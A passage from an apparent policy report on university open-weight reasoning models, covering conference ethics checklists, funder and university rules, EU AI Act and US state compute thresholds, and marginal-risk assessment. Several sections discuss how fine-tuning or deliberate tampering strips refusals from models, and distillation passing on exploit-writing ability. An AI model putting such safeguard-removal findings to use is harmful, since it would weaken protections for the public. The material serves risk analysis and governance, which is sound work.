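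| Intended use | Part of the code's advice on licences | A question on whether authors state it and whether it fits the terms of the material they used |
| A justified "No" | Generally no ground for rejection | No ground for rejection |
| Missing answers | Rejection without review if the checklist is missing | Rejection without review if authors systematically leave out justifications or section references |

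ACL Rolling Review puts less pressure on authors to publish weights because it doesn't ask whether others can get the model. It also asks less about safeguards. Authors who release a model with no restrictions could answer every question truthfully without mentioning this, unless they chose to discuss it as a risk.

The question about intended use could affect distillation. If a teacher model's terms allow only research, a student model trained on its reasoning traces should be used only for research too.

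ICML, another large machine learning conference, took a lighter approach. In its author guidelines, it asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, such as disinformation or loss of privacy, and it told reviewers to consider the guidelines in their evaluations (ICML, 2024).

### How carefully authors fill in checklists

In 2025, EMNLP published the checklists of its accepted papers, which let outsiders study them in bulk for the first time. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026), of the University of Aberdeen, collected all 3,214 checklists, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second track for accepted papers. Each checklist has 23 questions, giving 73,922 answers in total.

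They used software and a language model to extract the answers from the files. They then checked 2,911 extracted items from 71 papers against the originals and found three errors.

Authors answered "Yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than to those about ethics and effects on society. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Some of these authors may have been right, since a paper on the grammar of medieval letters, for example, might have no risks worth discussing. Jinnath and Zhao didn't judge the papers one by one.

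The "N/A" option probably accounts for most of the 53%. In the main track, the researchers counted only 223 justifications for a "No" to the risk question, equal to about 12% of papers. The ACL rules don't require authors to explain an "N/A", so it's the quickest answer.

The researchers then looked at 2,074 cases in which authors answered "No" to a question that applied to their paper and therefore had to explain why. About 45% of the explanations had ten words or fewer, and 213 were blank. Blank explanations were most common for the risk question, at 17.1%, compared with 3.1% for the question on the use of AI assistants.

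Word count is a crude measure of an explanation's quality. "We release no models, data or code" has seven words but would fully answer a question about licences. SATURN's justification for question 11 has 20 words, so it would count as adequate, although its reasoning is doubtful. The 45% is therefore a better measure of effort than of quality.

Some authors contradicted themselves by answering "No" when asked whether they had used or created any data, code or models, then "Yes" when asked whether they had documented them. In the main track, 281 checklists (15.5%) had at least one such contradiction. The study's abstract gives 6% for all checklists, which doesn't match the results in the body of the paper.

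Even a "Yes" can be hard to verify. Authors have to cite the section of the paper that supports each "Yes", and Jinnath and Zhao measured how often they cite the same sections again and again:

concentration = number of section references / number of different sections cited

A checklist with 18 references to 8 different sections scores 2.25, the median. In the main track, 132 checklists scored above 4, and the worst had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. Sometimes the cited section didn't answer the question. For example, authors who said they had discussed risks might cite a limitations section that covered only technical limitations.

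ACL Rolling Review can reject a paper for systematically missing justifications, but these papers were all accepted, so reviewers evidently let many gaps through. Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form make explanations mandatory and that reviewers look more closely at papers that don't discuss risks.

They also cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "Yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful researchers write better papers and can also answer "Yes" more often. But authors who notice the pattern have a reason to avoid "No", whatever the official rule is, so LEAD's authors deserve credit for plainly answering "No".

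The EMNLP papers cover all kinds of language research, and most don't involve releasing a reasoning model. Groups that release one might answer either more or less carefully than the others. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a checklist question alone would make many groups test their models.

### Reviews that begin after the release

A more basic limit of conference review is that the model is usually public before anyone reviews the paper. NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint with their names on it while the paper is under review, and university groups typically upload the weights at the same time. They have good reasons to hurry, since other groups are working on similar ideas and a model released six months late may no longer be interesting.

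If a group had posted its paper and weights on 1 May 2026, reviewers would have started reading the paper at least four weeks later, because NeurIPS (2026) scheduled its reviews for 29 May to 25 June. Area chairs had until 22 July to write their first assessments. An ethical concern raised on that last day would have reached the authors almost 12 weeks after the release.

Once a model's weights are public, the conference can still ask for a better discussion of risks, and the authors can correct the model card or upload a safer version. If the program chairs rejected the paper, the weights would stay online. Rejection might even make the problem less visible, because NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but lets authors decide whether to make the reviews of rejected papers public.

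Reviewers can't easily look at the public release. NeurIPS forbids them to search for the authors' identities, which the model's page would reveal. A reviewer who follows the rules may therefore never see the model card, the download count or users' reports of a jailbreak.

Requiring groups to keep their weights private until acceptance would solve the timing problem, but other researchers would wait months to check or build on the work, and groups whose papers were rejected might wait a year or more. Groups could also skip the conference. A checklist can have an effect earlier if authors read it while planning the project, as ACL Rolling Review advises. A student who knows in January that they will have to answer questions about safeguards on a form in May has time to run a safety benchmark before uploading anything.

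### A proposal for tiered disclosure

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at Oxford proposed stricter rules in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026). Their main concern is that a company may say its most capable model is safe enough to release but withhold the tests that would let others check. The researchers want NeurIPS to require evidence for such claims before publishing them.

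Authors would list every safety claim in the paper and assign each to one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing the tests creates no material risk | Test requests, code, scoring rules and the exact model version | The full result |
| Controlled | Publishing would be risky, but experts can review the tests in confidence | Private access for reviewers and a public summary | A strong but qualified result |
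| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | A public explanation of why | Background information only, not that a model is safe to release |

Authors would also have to say which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which filters or other components, and how uncertain the results are. The proposal would add five questions to the checklist. Most authors would need only a few minutes to answer the first, which is whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim. Those who answer "Yes" might need several hours for the rest.

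The plan would start with the new questions alone. In the second year, a confidential panel of five to seven experts would test the controlled tier on at most five papers. Penalties for breaking the rules and visible labels on papers would follow in the third year. NeurIPS's 2026 checklist includes none of the five questions.

One objection is that some tests are too dangerous to share, such as those that measure how much a model can help with biological weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that medical ethics boards and security agencies already review sensitive material in confidence, and that authors who can't allow confidential review should claim less. Another objection is that companies would stop submitting papers. The reply is that companies want the credibility of peer review, and shouldn't get it for claims that nobody is allowed to check.

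Most university releases would fall outside the proposal. One way for a model to qualify as frontier is by the amount of computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations taken from European law. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A 7B model trained on 22 trillion tokens, the amount MBZUAI used for four of its newest models, would need about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. A 32B model would need about 4 × 10²⁴. At 70B the figure is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the line. Among the university-linked releases, only the largest K2-Horizon model, with 375B parameters, looks likely to be near or above it.

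A smaller model can also qualify if the paper reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make weapons, whatever the result. The researchers' worked example is a hypothetical 7B model. This rule could discourage testing, because a group that tests for these abilities and reports the results would take on extra paperwork, while a group that tests nothing would avoid it by answering "No" to the opening question.

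The proposal also applies to claims rather than to the release of weights. SATURN's paper is about solving logic puzzles, so the proposal probably wouldn't cover it, even though the group released two models and said they posed no foreseeable risk of misuse. Vishwarupe and colleagues are worried about companies that make strong safety claims and withhold the evidence. University groups more often publish everything an outsider needs to test a model, without making any claim about its safety.

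Ai2 could meet the requirements of the plan's public tier almost at once, since it already publishes its models and the program that runs its tests. It would also have to state plainly that its safety scores leave out reasoning traces. The controlled tier would have suited the documents on biological threats that O'Brien and colleagues withheld.

A better opening question for university groups would be whether the paper releases a general-purpose model. Authors who answer "Yes" could then report how often the model complies with harmful requests before and after their training, or explain why they didn't measure it. They could do this with public benchmarks, without a confidential panel. This approach would also treat LEAD and SATURN alike, because both would have to give a number or a reason.

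## What do funders, universities and the law require?

A group has to follow its funder's terms, its university's rules and the law even if it never submits a paper to a conference. NeurIPS also requires authors to follow those funder and university rules. Public funders and European law both give groups reasons to publish openly. The EU's AI Act also requires safety testing, but only above an amount of computing that few university models, if any, have reached.

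### What funders ask for

In August, Ai2 (2025) announced awards of $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from the chip company Nvidia. The money is for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project to build fully open models for American scientists. The NSF explains in its own announcement that powerful models now cost more to create than university laboratories can afford. It also links the award to the White House's aim for the United States to produce the world's leading open models.

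The purpose of the award is therefore openness, which even a safe closed model would not achieve. The NSF doesn't mention safety testing in the announcement. The grant agreement may contain conditions that the announcement omits, but they would be less prominent than the promise to publish.

The project will build on Olmo, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page. Neither Ai2 nor the NSF says that the award paid for Olmo 3, which came out three months after the announcement. Ai2 has since switched on the project's first Nvidia computers and says others will be able to reuse and extend each training run.

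A funder that wanted safety testing could afford it. Ai2 estimates that the computing for Olmo 3 32B cost $2.75 million, based on 1,024 processors running for 56 days at $2 per hour each. One percent of the OMAI award would be $1.5 million, more than half of that computing cost.

MBZUAI launched the first K2 Think with the Abu Dhabi company G42, whose chief executive sits on the university's board. The launch announcement (MBZUAI, 2025) gives no funding terms, so it is unclear whether any of the institute's backers require openness or testing.

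The institute has its own standard, "360-open", which requires a developer to publish the training data or an exact recipe for it, along with the training logs and settings. MBZUAI also ran 72 safety tests of 200 prompts each on K2-V2, the base for K2 Think V2, and reported that about 86% of the responses were safe. An institute that sets its own rules can do more than its funders ask, but it can also drop a test from the next release without breaking an agreement.

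Smaller groups often rely on ordinary research grants. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, expects publicly funded research data to be as open as legal, ethical and commercial limits allow. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has a similar rule and also asks applicants to check their projects for ethical issues, including some about AI. This check may prompt a group to plan for misuse, but applicants do it before the project starts, when nobody can yet measure how often the finished model will comply with harmful requests.

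Free computing time could come with conditions too. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a law mainly about large AI developers, also includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, if the state budget funds it. The cluster is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the law doesn't require users to test their models. It leaves recommendations on how to choose projects to a consortium, which could propose requiring a short safety test for projects that will publish weights.

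### Why ethics boards seldom see a model

University ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, protect people who take part in research. NeurIPS also tells authors, in its code of ethics, to go through their institution's review when researchers or a technical system interact directly with human participants. A laboratory that trains a model on mathematics problems has no participants, so it usually has nothing to submit for review.

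Suppose the laboratory then asks 50 students to try the model. The board would review the study for consent, privacy and any risk to the students. It wouldn't normally consider what a stranger might do with the downloaded weights. Under American federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research when they weigh its risks.

This can make testing a model harder to arrange than releasing it. A group that recruits people to red-team its model may need the board's approval, because reading disturbing answers for hours can harm the testers. If the group released the model without testing it, the board would probably never hear of the release.

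Dual-use research is work that could serve both good and harmful purposes. The United States developed its rules for such research around laboratory experiments with dangerous pathogens and toxins. A general reasoning model involves neither, so the rules don't ordinarily cover its weights. Biological models are a harder case, since a scientist can use a model like Evo 2 to design a virus before anyone handles one.

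Stanford has tried a broader review, the Ethics and Society Review, which asks researchers applying for certain internal grants to describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. They receive the money only after the review, so they have a reason to take the questions seriously, but reviewers see the proposal before there is a finished model to test. To catch a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests, a university would need another check between training and upload, which could be as simple as a supervisor reading two benchmark scores.

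### When publishing weights brings a model under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The rules apply to any developer who places such a model on the EU market, including a laboratory in California or Abu Dhabi. The European Commission interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations).

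The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A laboratory can therefore train a model and test it privately without taking on any of these duties.

Publishing the weights can end the pre-market exemption, even if the model is free. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it for the first time to a public repository for direct download.

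A university could still argue that uploading a model doesn't make it available on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A doctoral student who posts a model alongside a paper doesn't seem to be engaged in commercial activity. MBZUAI would find this harder to argue for K2-Horizon, whose largest model is meant for businesses.

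The Commission's examples don't settle this, but a footnote to its guidelines gives universities some support. When the Commission chose the threshold for general-purpose models, it first considered several small research models. It dropped them because academic groups and other non-commercial developers had trained them only for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

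The exemption for scientific research is also open to dispute. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) describes research models as fully or partly exempt. But research has to be the model's sole purpose, and releasing weights under the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone build a product with them. A cautious group would assume that the Act covers a general-purpose model on Hugging Face. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

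In a joint project, the Commission considers the coordinator of the consortium to be usually responsible, though sometimes the consortium itself is. Members of a project like OpenThoughts, which has authors at ten universities, would do well to decide who is responsible before the upload.

### What an open release still has to include

A developer of an ordinary general-purpose model has five main duties, and an open-source release removes three of them:

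| Duty | Does it apply to an open-source model? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

Neither of the remaining duties concerns safety. A university that publishes a typical open model has to tell the public what it trained the model on, but it doesn't have to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. To qualify for the exemptions, it must also publish information on the model's capabilities and limitations. It could report lost refusals in that part of the model card, but the Commission doesn't specify any test.

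The exemptions also require a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely, as Apache 2.0 does. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use, like the terms Stanford chose for Alpaca, does not qualify. A group that restricts its model out of caution can therefore have more paperwork than one that releases it under an open licence.

The Commission allows some precautions. A group can verify users before they download the model, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country. If it collects personal data to do this, it may use the data only for the model's security and not for profit. The licence can also prohibit specific uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A university could therefore require users to fill in an application form before downloading its weights without losing the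 exemptions.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers who released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model, although for open weights a recall could only stop new downloads from official pages.

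### How much computing do university models use?

The strictest duties depend mainly on how much total computation is used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶.

| Training computing, in operations | Main duties under the EU AI Act | Main duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
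|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | Usually none | None |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ | Copyright policy and training summary, plus documentation if the model isn't open-source | None |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | All of these, plus safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | None |
| Above 10²⁶ | As in the row above | A basic transparency report and incident reports; safety assessments too for developers with high revenue |

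The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the model's number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about 2 operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about 4 more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights, which gives the factor of 6. The Commission gives the same formula for large models that use all their parameters for every token.

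MBZUAI's K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) reports 12.25 trillion tokens of pre-training, followed by four further stages with 2.72 trillion tokens in total. That gives

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (14.97 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens, then used about 0.3 trillion more in later stages:

C = 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

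| Model | Operations | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of the American 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% | 1.1% |

Both models are far above 10²³, so they normally count as general-purpose, but neither reaches the level at which the EU requires safety testing.

The estimates leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but including them is unlikely to change the result. K2-V2 would need another 8.8 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 processor can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second. Even if all 1,024 of Ai2's processors had run at that speed for Olmo 3's full 56 days, they would have performed 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold.

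Developers have to count the computing used to generate synthetic data, including any examples they discarded, toward the systemic-risk threshold unless the data is publicly accessible. K2-V2's training data includes solutions that other models wrote for more than 250 million mathematics problems. MBZUAI published its synthetic data, so it doesn't need to count the computing behind the published examples. A company that trained the same model on private synthetic data would have a higher total.

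K2-Horizon, however, could reach 10²⁵ operations. If its largest model uses all 375 billion parameters for every token, training on 4.4 trillion tokens would be enough. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and if this one does too, it would need more tokens.

If the model crossed the threshold, MBZUAI would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. It could plausibly argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, since it still trails them on expert-level science questions. But MBZUAI's duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument. Good safeguards wouldn't exempt it, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

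### Groups that fine-tune someone else's model

Most university laboratories start from a company's model, and they have lighter obligations under the AI Act. The Commission considers a group responsible for a modified model only if the changes are significant. Its rough test is whether the group used more than a third as much computing power as the original developer.

OpenThinker3-7B is well below that level. Alibaba reports training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a 7B version took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.5 × 10²³. Guha and colleagues trained OpenThinker3 for 25,000 GPU-hours. If they used H100s at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the total would be

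25,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 4.5 × 10²²

or about 6% of the original. The 22,000 GPU-hours that went into generating reasoning traces don't count here, because for models below the systemic-risk level the Commission counts only computing that directly updates the weights.

The answer could have been different if Alibaba had kept its figures secret. When a group can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the limit falls to a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², unless the original model poses systemic risk. OpenThinker3 would slightly exceed that lower limit. Even then, the group would have duties only for its own changes, such as summarizing the data it added.

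The one-third rule spares thousands of small projects from paperwork, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how many of its refusals are lost. Stanford's 32B s1.1 lost many of its refusals after training on about a thousand examples, and under the rule neither Stanford nor Alibaba would have to test the modified model. The Commission could reply that its strictest rules are for the most advanced models, and that a 32B model with weaker refusals is still not one of them.

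### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act explicitly exempts universities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

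The exemption covers accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also covers Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. It would protect a laboratory at Cornell or Columbia, but it doesn't mention universities elsewhere, such as Stanford or MBZUAI, or independent nonprofits like Ai2. A New York university that ran its model as a commercial service might lose the protection, since that would go beyond academic research.

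California's law has no such exemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which compares the two laws before New York's amendments, lists this as a difference. SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its AI chapter doesn't define "person". A private university such as Stanford could probably count as one, but it is less clear whether a public university such as Berkeley could, because it is part of the state.

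The question is mostly theoretical for now, because 10²⁶ operations would take about 56 million processor-hours at half the peak speed of an H100. At Ai2's price of $2 per hour, that would cost $112 million, about three-quarters of Ai2's award from the NSF and Nvidia.

If a university crossed the threshold in California, it would have to publish a short report with the model's intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including publishing a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Many large research universities take in more than that. If the law treated the whole university as the developer, even a small laboratory could have the same duties as a large AI company and face penalties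 of up to $1 million per violation.

Both states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the computing threshold. A laboratory that made small changes to a company's frontier model would still seem to be outside the main duties, because both laws define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing. The original RAISE Act also covered smaller models distilled from larger ones, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The exclusion matters to universities because distillation is one of their main ways of making reasoning models.

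Some universities opposed the New York law anyway. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions had spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against it, which may have reached more than two million people. Earlier versions of the bill had also exempted universities' academic research, so the institutions were not simply trying to protect their own laboratories.

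California may change which models its law covers. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account the views of academics and open-source developers. The updates are meant to keep the law focused on the most advanced models, so the threshold seems more likely to rise than to fall. But the legislature also noted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could pose catastrophic risks in the future and might need a separate law.

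## How much risk do these releases add?

A model that complies with harmful requests adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Thinking Machines used this argument when it published Inkling, and university groups could too. Whether they would be right depends on the model, the kind of harm and the alternatives.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available:

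1. Name the threat, including who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps for assessing risk to two threats. In early 2024, they judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged that open image generators added considerable risk of fake sexual images. These generators let people without technical skill make such images of a specific person, many could run on a phone or laptop, and the images had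 already harmed people. Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

### K2 Think V2 as a test case

K2 Think V2, the 70B model from the university institute MBZUAI, is a useful example because outsiders have measured its abilities. One possible threat is a lone attacker who can program and wants a model to write exploits. That attacker can already use Metasploit, a free security-testing tool, and programs that search software for flaws. Defenders layer their protections so that one flaw isn't enough to break in, and many companies pay people who report flaws.

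K2 Think V2 also has to be compared with other models that the attacker could download. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave MBZUAI's model a score of 11 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several ability tests. The median for comparable open models was 8. That month, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models, listed much higher scores for three others.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes per parameter | Intelligence Index |
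|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think V2 | 70B | 140 GB | 11 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27B | 54 GB | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753B | 1.5 TB | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7T | 3.4 TB | 53 |

Artificial Analysis revises the index often, so these scores may come from different versions. K2 Think V2 scored 24.1 on an older version, probably 4.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Even 24.1 is less than half of Qwen 3.8's score, and the Qwen model also needs much less memory.

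Qwen 3.8 came out months after K2 Think V2, so comparing them indicates how much risk the MBZUAI model adds now, not how much it added in January 2026. But strong alternatives were already available then. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI releases K2 V2 open-source reasoning model* described the base model, K2-V2, as approaching the performance of Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had released the previous April. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss were also public by August 2025, according to Lambert's timeline.

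MBZUAI's K2 Think V2 is better at answering questions than at working with tools. Artificial Analysis scored it at 71.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 6.8% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Developing an exploit usually requires working with tools. Software makers can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and defences that work against the stronger open models should work against this one.

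K2 Think V2 probably adds very little to the risk from exploits, but this conclusion is uncertain. The index measures general ability, not exploit writing, and MBZUAI has not reported testing a copy without refusals. The comparison also assumes that attackers choose the most capable model they can run. An assessment of another threat, such as biological weapons, would have to start again from the first step.

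### Model size and hidden danger

Most university reasoning models are smaller than K2 Think V2, and many are modified versions of weights a company had already published. A determined attacker can cheaply remove the refusals from a company's original model, such as Qwen, so they gain almost nothing from a university version that refuses fewer requests. They do benefit from any improvement in reasoning, but only until a company releases a better model of the same size.

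Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger refusals hide at different model sizes. The researchers, from the safety organization FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Many of the university models of early 2025 started from Qwen2.5. For each model, they calculated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

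Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the WMDP test of dangerous knowledge. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model helps with. The safety gap is how much the product of these two numbers rises when someone removes the model's safeguards.

The gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size in both families. On biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, compared with up to 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards. Multiplying accuracy by 95% compliance would give the smallest model a score of 0.52 and the largest 0.81. With safeguards in place, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, so a developer who tested only those versions would have missed the difference.

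These results support the view that small models add little risk. The smallest model scored 55%, not far above the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. But the measure is only a rough proxy, since a model that answers harmless biology questions may do worse on dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested only two model families, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

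The argument from size doesn't apply to every university-linked release. MBZUAI (2026) called its K2-Horizon family the largest fully open AI models in history. The biggest has 375 billion parameters, close to the top of the range in which Dombrowski and colleagues found the largest gaps.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model would help someone do dangerous work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

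The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the procedures. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

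AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), although this difference could be chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

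So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Participants also didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial doesn't show whether they could have made a virus on their own. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

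The age of the models also limits what the trial can show. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. By December 2026, even the newest was more than 15 months old. According to Willison, the free Qwen 3.8 27B now has the same Intelligence Index score as GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model much newer than those in the trial. The trial is therefore reassuring about a model like OpenThinker3-7B, which was far weaker than the ones participants used, but it provides little evidence about the best models that people can download today.

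### Why the added risk may not be negligible

When a group publishes its data and training code, others can apply them to a stronger model. Guha and colleagues trained OpenThinker3 from a Qwen2.5 model on 1.2 million examples, which would also work with newer base models. Within months of the first K2 Think, MBZUAI (2026) announced a move from a 32B base model to a stronger 70B one.

Comparing finished models misses this effect. If C(b, d) is the share of dangerous tasks that base model b completes after training on data d, a better measure of what new data adds is

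max C(b, new data) − max C(b, old data)

where each maximum is over all the base models that people can download. Suppose a new dataset raises a 7B model's score from 20% to 30%, while the best open model already scores 60%. The 7B model seems to add nothing. But if the same data would raise the best model to 63%, the release adds 3 percentage points. The true addition may often be zero, because companies have usually trained the strongest open models to reason more thoroughly than a university could. Any safety examples in the published data would carry over as well.

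Kapoor and colleagues designed their test for intentional misuse, so it leaves out people who trust a model too much. A school might build a homework assistant on OpenThinker3, expecting it to refuse the same requests as the Qwen model it came from. If pupils sent it 200 requests like those in HarmBench, it would give seriously harmful replies to about 111, compared with 29 for the Qwen model. The risk to the school should be judged against the model it would otherwise have used, even if a hacker could have found a worse one elsewhere.

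Dombrowski and colleagues describe a developer who fine-tunes a model for harmless work, accidentally weakens its safeguards, and then publishes it or offers it as an online service. Malicious users could then get help from the model without removing any safeguards themselves.

Agents are a further concern because they can carry out a plan as well as describe it. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had written working exploits without human guidance. University models are far less capable, but small gains in reliability matter more when a task has many steps. If an agent has a 95% chance of success at each step, independent of the others, it has a 19% chance of completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack like NIST's. With a 99% chance at each step, it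 has a 72% chance of completing them all.

K2 Think V2 is a weak agent, so this adds little to its risk. K2-Horizon is a more serious case, because MBZUAI trained its largest model to use tools. Thinking Machines says that finding a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", because the model may also make existing ones easier to use.

### The dispute over distillation

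University groups often train their models on a stronger model's reasoning traces, a form of distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, presents distillation without permission as a safety risk. OpenAI argues that a student model can learn to find software flaws or assist with biology without also learning to refuse dangerous requests, according to a Japanese news report on the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

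OpenAI supported this with an experiment. It had one of its most capable models do programming and defensive security work, then trained two copies of a student model on the results. For one copy, the training data included only the reasoning summaries that ordinary users can see. For the other, it included the full traces. OpenAI then gave both copies a little reinforcement learning and tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws, and SEC-bench Pro, another security test.

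| Test and stage | Tokens allowed | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
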